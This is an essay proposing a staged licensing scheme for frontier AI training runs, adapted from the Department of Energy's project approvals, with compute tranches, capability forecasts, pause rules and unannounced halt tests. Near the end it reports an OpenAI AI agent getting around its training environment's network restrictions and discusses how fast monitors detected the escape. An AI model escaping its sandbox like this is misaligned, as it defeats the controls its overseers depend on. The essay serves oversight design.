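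The reviews take up to 110 days in total. The 65 days before training can overlap with the developer's preparation. Another 15 days interrupt the run, and the remaining 30 fall between the end of training and release. Under the earlier assumptions, the 15-day interruption would waste about $16 million of the cluster's value if the developer found other work for most of the chips.

**Purpose.** The agency asks only what could go wrong, because a private company, unlike a DOE program office at CD-0, doesn't have to show that anyone needs its new model. The developer goes through a published list of hazards and explains which apply. A company that wants a better programming model would have to include hacking, even if it had no plans to sell to security firms.

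**Approach.** In place of DOE's analysis of alternatives at CD-1, the developer compares ways of training the model, such as leaving out data on dangerous viruses, and explains its choice. The agency can't reject a plan just because it would have chosen a different one, but it can reject a plan whose security is too weak for its hazards.

Anthropic recently held itself to a similar standard. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive as saying that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had forced the delay, which Amodei called very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

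The developer forecasts the model's scores on tests of five dangerous abilities at several points in the run. Each forecast is a range that should contain the true result 90 percent of the time. These ranges take the place of DOE's performance baseline and are useful only if they are fairly narrow.

Small models often score close to zero on hard tests, which leaves no trend for predicting how a larger model will score. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a new method that may help. The researchers gave models part of the solution, measured how scores rose as they gave more of it, and used the pattern to predict what a larger model would score with no help. Across several families of models, the method cut the median prediction error from 21 percentage points to 4.3.

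If forecasting errors follow a bell curve, a 90 percent range extends about 2.4 times the median error on each side of the forecast. Suppose the developer predicts a score of 30 percent on a hacking test. With the older method, the range would be 0 to 81 percent, and almost any result would fall within it. With hints, it would be roughly 20 to 40 percent, which is narrow enough to use. But the researchers tested their method on mathematics problems and exam questions, and the largest model in their most detailed test used 10²³ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of this run's compute.

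Researchers may also find warning signs inside a model. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) examined small public models and found that an internal mechanism for copying repeated text formed before the models could copy it well, about 4 billion training tokens earlier in one model and 20 billion in another. Copying text is a very simple ability, and nobody has shown that hacking has a similar precursor.

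A developer could avoid exceeding its forecast by predicting very high scores. The scheme discourages this by requiring the developer to have safeguards strong enough for the top of each forecast range in place before training starts, so an inflated forecast costs money. The separate forecasting team also makes its own prediction.

The developer already has the money and chips, so the first three approvals don't release any. An agency could reasonably merge these approvals for a model much like the previous one, as DOE does for an ordinary office building.

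### Releasing the compute in tranches

| Cumulative share | Compute in this tranche | Cumulative compute | Training time | Value of the computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 22 hours | $19 million |
| 10 percent | 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 days | $170 million |
| 100 percent | 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 81 days | $1.7 billion |

The 1 percent tranche ends at the European Union's compute threshold and the 10 percent tranche at California's. The 1 percent checkpoint, after 22 hours of training, reveals little about a model that will get a hundred times as much compute, so the inspectors use this review to test the controls. They order a halt without warning, time the response and check that the developer can resume from a saved checkpoint. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that a power to stop which nobody has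 used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". They also want developers to publish how long building and checking a model each take. For this run, the figures would be 90 days for building and up to 110 for checking.

Outside evaluators test the model's abilities at 10 percent of the run's compute. The final tranche then multiplies the compute by ten, which is a large increase to make without another test. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute and set the warning level low enough to leave a sixfold safety margin, so that training could continue during the tests. A tenfold tranche would exceed that margin.

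The scheme therefore adds a test at 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, on the 36th day of training, and another at the end of pretraining on the 72nd. Each takes up to ten days, and training continues unless the results break the rule described below. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic said its techniques couldn't predict the sixfold margin with confidence, so in one area it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. An agency that enforced ten-day deadlines could easily cause similar rushed testing.

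The test on the 72nd day is there because a model can improve suddenly when its training changes. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, tested checkpoints of a model on real software repairs. Its success rate rose from 10 percent to 27 percent during the stage that introduced longer texts and records resembling the work of AI agents. Two later stages together added only about three percentage points. An agency that looked only at the share of compute used could miss such a jump, so the developer must also announce any major change in the training data.

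Testing during development is already common practice in Europe. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers agree to run light tests at points they can define by compute or stage of development, and a full assessment before putting a model on the market. The code doesn't require them to wait for anyone's approval in between, so the tranches would mainly add that wait.

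The agency could also measure tranches by loss, which falls as methods improve even if compute stays the same. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but pointed out that pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, added that companies could game the measure, though they would accept it as part of a larger scheme. For a licence, compute is the safer legal limit because inspectors can check it against records. Loss is still worth reporting because an unexpected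 drop would show that something in the training had changed.

### When the model beats its forecast

The scheme keeps the US Department of Energy's choice between ending a project and approving a new baseline, but it has to reverse part of the department's deviation rule. The department doesn't require validation of a deviation that benefits the project, such as a lower cost, an earlier finish or a significant enhancement of its scope. An unexpectedly capable model would look like an enhancement under that rule, even though it is the surprise an AI regulator most needs to hear about.

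The adapted rule has four steps:

1. A deviation occurs when a checkpoint scores above its range on a hazard test, or when the developer wants to change the plan in a way that could raise the forecast.
2. The developer makes a new forecast. If it exceeds what the approved safeguards cover, training pauses.
3. The developer has five days to explain the cause, and outside evaluators check the explanation with their own tests.
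4. The agency then has ten days to end the run, allow it to continue with more safeguards, or approve a revised plan.

The second step prevents constant interruptions. Five hazard tests at four checkpoints produce 20 scores, and even if the ranges are right, each score has a 5 percent chance of exceeding its range. If the errors were independent, about 64 percent of runs would have at least one deviation by chance. The true figure would be lower, since a model that is better than expected at one task is often better at others, but deviations would still be too common to stop training for each one.

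In the example, the model scores 52 percent on the hacking test at 10²⁶ FLOP, above the expected range of 20 to 40. Real models have also exceeded expectations. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts Anthropic's Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. In the model's system card, Anthropic (2026) described a "striking leap" over its predecessor on many tests.

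The evaluators first check whether the answers had leaked into the training data by giving the model unpublished hacking tasks. The score barely changes, so the ability is real. The developer had expected the finished model to score 45 percent and had planned safeguards for scores up to 55 percent. It now forecasts 70 percent, so training stays paused. The evaluators found the problem on the fourth day of a ten-day review, and the extra steps could delay the run by another nine days.

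The agency has three choices.

If the agency **stops the run**, the developer loses about $190 million of computing and the future value of the model, but it can use the remaining $1.7 billion of chip time for something else. Stopping is much more realistic here, with 90 percent of the compute unused, than it was for DOE's X-ray source, which had already used more than half of its revised budget when it missed its baseline. The agency should stop the run if nobody can say what safeguards the finished model would need.

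The developer might add safeguards, such as disconnecting the cluster from the internet, giving fewer staff access to the weights and testing the model after every doubling of compute. This makes sense if the safeguards can be ready within days or weeks.

**Approve a revised plan.** The developer might drop hacking tasks from reinforcement learning or lower the compute ceiling to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Either change would require new forecasts and restart the 25-day review.

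In this case the agency asks for more safeguards and releases only enough compute to reach 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes nine more days of training. The next test will show whether the new forecast is better than the old one. The agency also requires the developer's new ranges to contain the true score 95 percent of the time, following DOE's suggestion that projects with a new baseline consider analysing their risks at a higher confidence level.

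OpenAI has made similar choices on its own. In August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a coming model might reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety work. OpenAI paused again in September after an AI agent got around the network restrictions of its training environment. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, it decided not to restart the affected run and planned a new one with more measures to align the model. So a developer can abandon a frontier run and stay in business, but in this case OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

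### When a better chip arrives

Suppose instead that the run goes as forecast. On the 45th day, with half the compute used, the developer gets new chips that would double the cluster's speed. Moving the run would take a week, but the remaining half would then take 22 or 23 days instead of 45, so training would finish about two weeks early.

If the developer keeps to the same methods and ceiling, the forecast shouldn't change. DOE's exemption for an earlier finish works well here, so the developer doesn't need a new forecast. The agency also borrows DOE's check on technology that changes after CD-2, and sends inspectors to examine the security and logging on the new machines. The inspectors repeat a short stretch of training on both sets of chips and compare the results. This takes five days and happens during the move.

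The developer might prefer to keep its original end date and use the extra speed to do more training. It would then reach about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a third above the ceiling of 10²⁷. It would need a revised plan to go past the ceiling, but it could keep training up to it while the agency considered the request.

Faster chips also leave less time for testing. Reinforcement learning would have taken 18 days on the old chips but takes nine on the new ones, and the test at the end of pretraining can take ten, so training could finish before anyone had the results. The agency should approve the move only if the developer agrees to wait for that test. Even with the wait, the faster chips would save time overall.

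### Which parts come from DOE

| Element | Origin | How it compares with DOE's version |
|---|---|---|
| Five gates in a fixed order | Copied | Same sequence, and the agency can merge early gates |
| Review limits of 10 and 25 days | Copied | DOE uses them for some early documents |
| Statement of need | Altered | Covers hazards, not whether anyone needs the model |
| Comparison of alternatives | Altered | The developer makes it, and hazards matter more than cost |
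| Independent second estimate | Altered | Predicts abilities instead of cost |
| Performance baseline | Altered | Sets a range for dangerous abilities and a ceiling on compute |
| Compute tranches | New | DOE approves the rest of the construction at CD-3 |
| Unannounced test of the power to stop | New | No equivalent among the Critical Decisions |
| Choice between stopping and a new plan | Copied | Adds a separate option for more safeguards |
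| Analysis of causes after a deviation | Copied | Much shorter deadline |
| Pause during a serious deviation | New | DOE can keep building while officials decide |
| Exemption for beneficial deviations | Altered | Covers speed but not greater ability |
| Separate approvals for occupancy and operation | Altered | Become approvals for internal use and release |
| Control over the money | Replaced | A licence required by law |

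### Drug trials and nuclear licences

Drug companies and nuclear operators own what they build but still need permission at several stages. Mark and Scher offer both industries as models for approving AI. A new drug goes through laboratory research, trials in people and a review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which continues to monitor safety after the drug goes on sale. Trials in people usually have three phases, which resemble compute tranches because each phase has more participants than the last. A company can generally begin these trials 30 days after applying unless the FDA objects. That default is reasonable when the first trial involves a few dozen closely watched volunteers, but it would be riskier for a model that might escape from its test environment.

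The other difference is that a drug keeps the same active ingredient from the first trial phase to the last, so evidence about it accumulates. A model changes as it trains, so test results at 10 percent of its compute can only support a forecast about the model at 100 percent.

Nuclear plants traditionally need one licence to build and another to operate. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also requires applicants to show that a large core meltdown would occur less than once in 10,000 years with their reactor design. An AI agency has no comparable figure for checking a safety case. The commission has nearly 3,000 employees to oversee 54 plants. If 20 runs a year each needed the full 110 days of review, the AI agency would need at least six teams working every day of the year.

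A company that builds a reactor with only a construction permit risks owning a plant it can't operate. Similarly, an AI developer could finish training and then fail the review for internal use, leaving it with a $1.9 billion model that its own staff weren't allowed to run. Since 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has also offered a combined licence that settles most questions before construction. An AI agency couldn't offer that much certainty, because the most important evidence won't exist until the model is trained.

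### Where the scheme would probably fail first

The staged authorisation is weakest during reinforcement learning, in the last 18 days of the run. Forecasts are less reliable there because post-training can change a model's performance substantially and produces large differences between models with similar compute, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes. Earlier checkpoints may also be a poor guide to the final model. Epoch AI found that the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to partners in April was much stronger than an early internal checkpoint. By this stage the developer has also used about $1.5 billion of computing, and everyone involved will want to finish.

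Harm could also happen much faster than any review. When OpenAI's agent escaped in September, the company's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received the alert three minutes later. Evaluators with a ten-day deadline could not have caught it. Before approving the start of training, inspectors should stage an agent's escape and measure how long the developer takes to notice.
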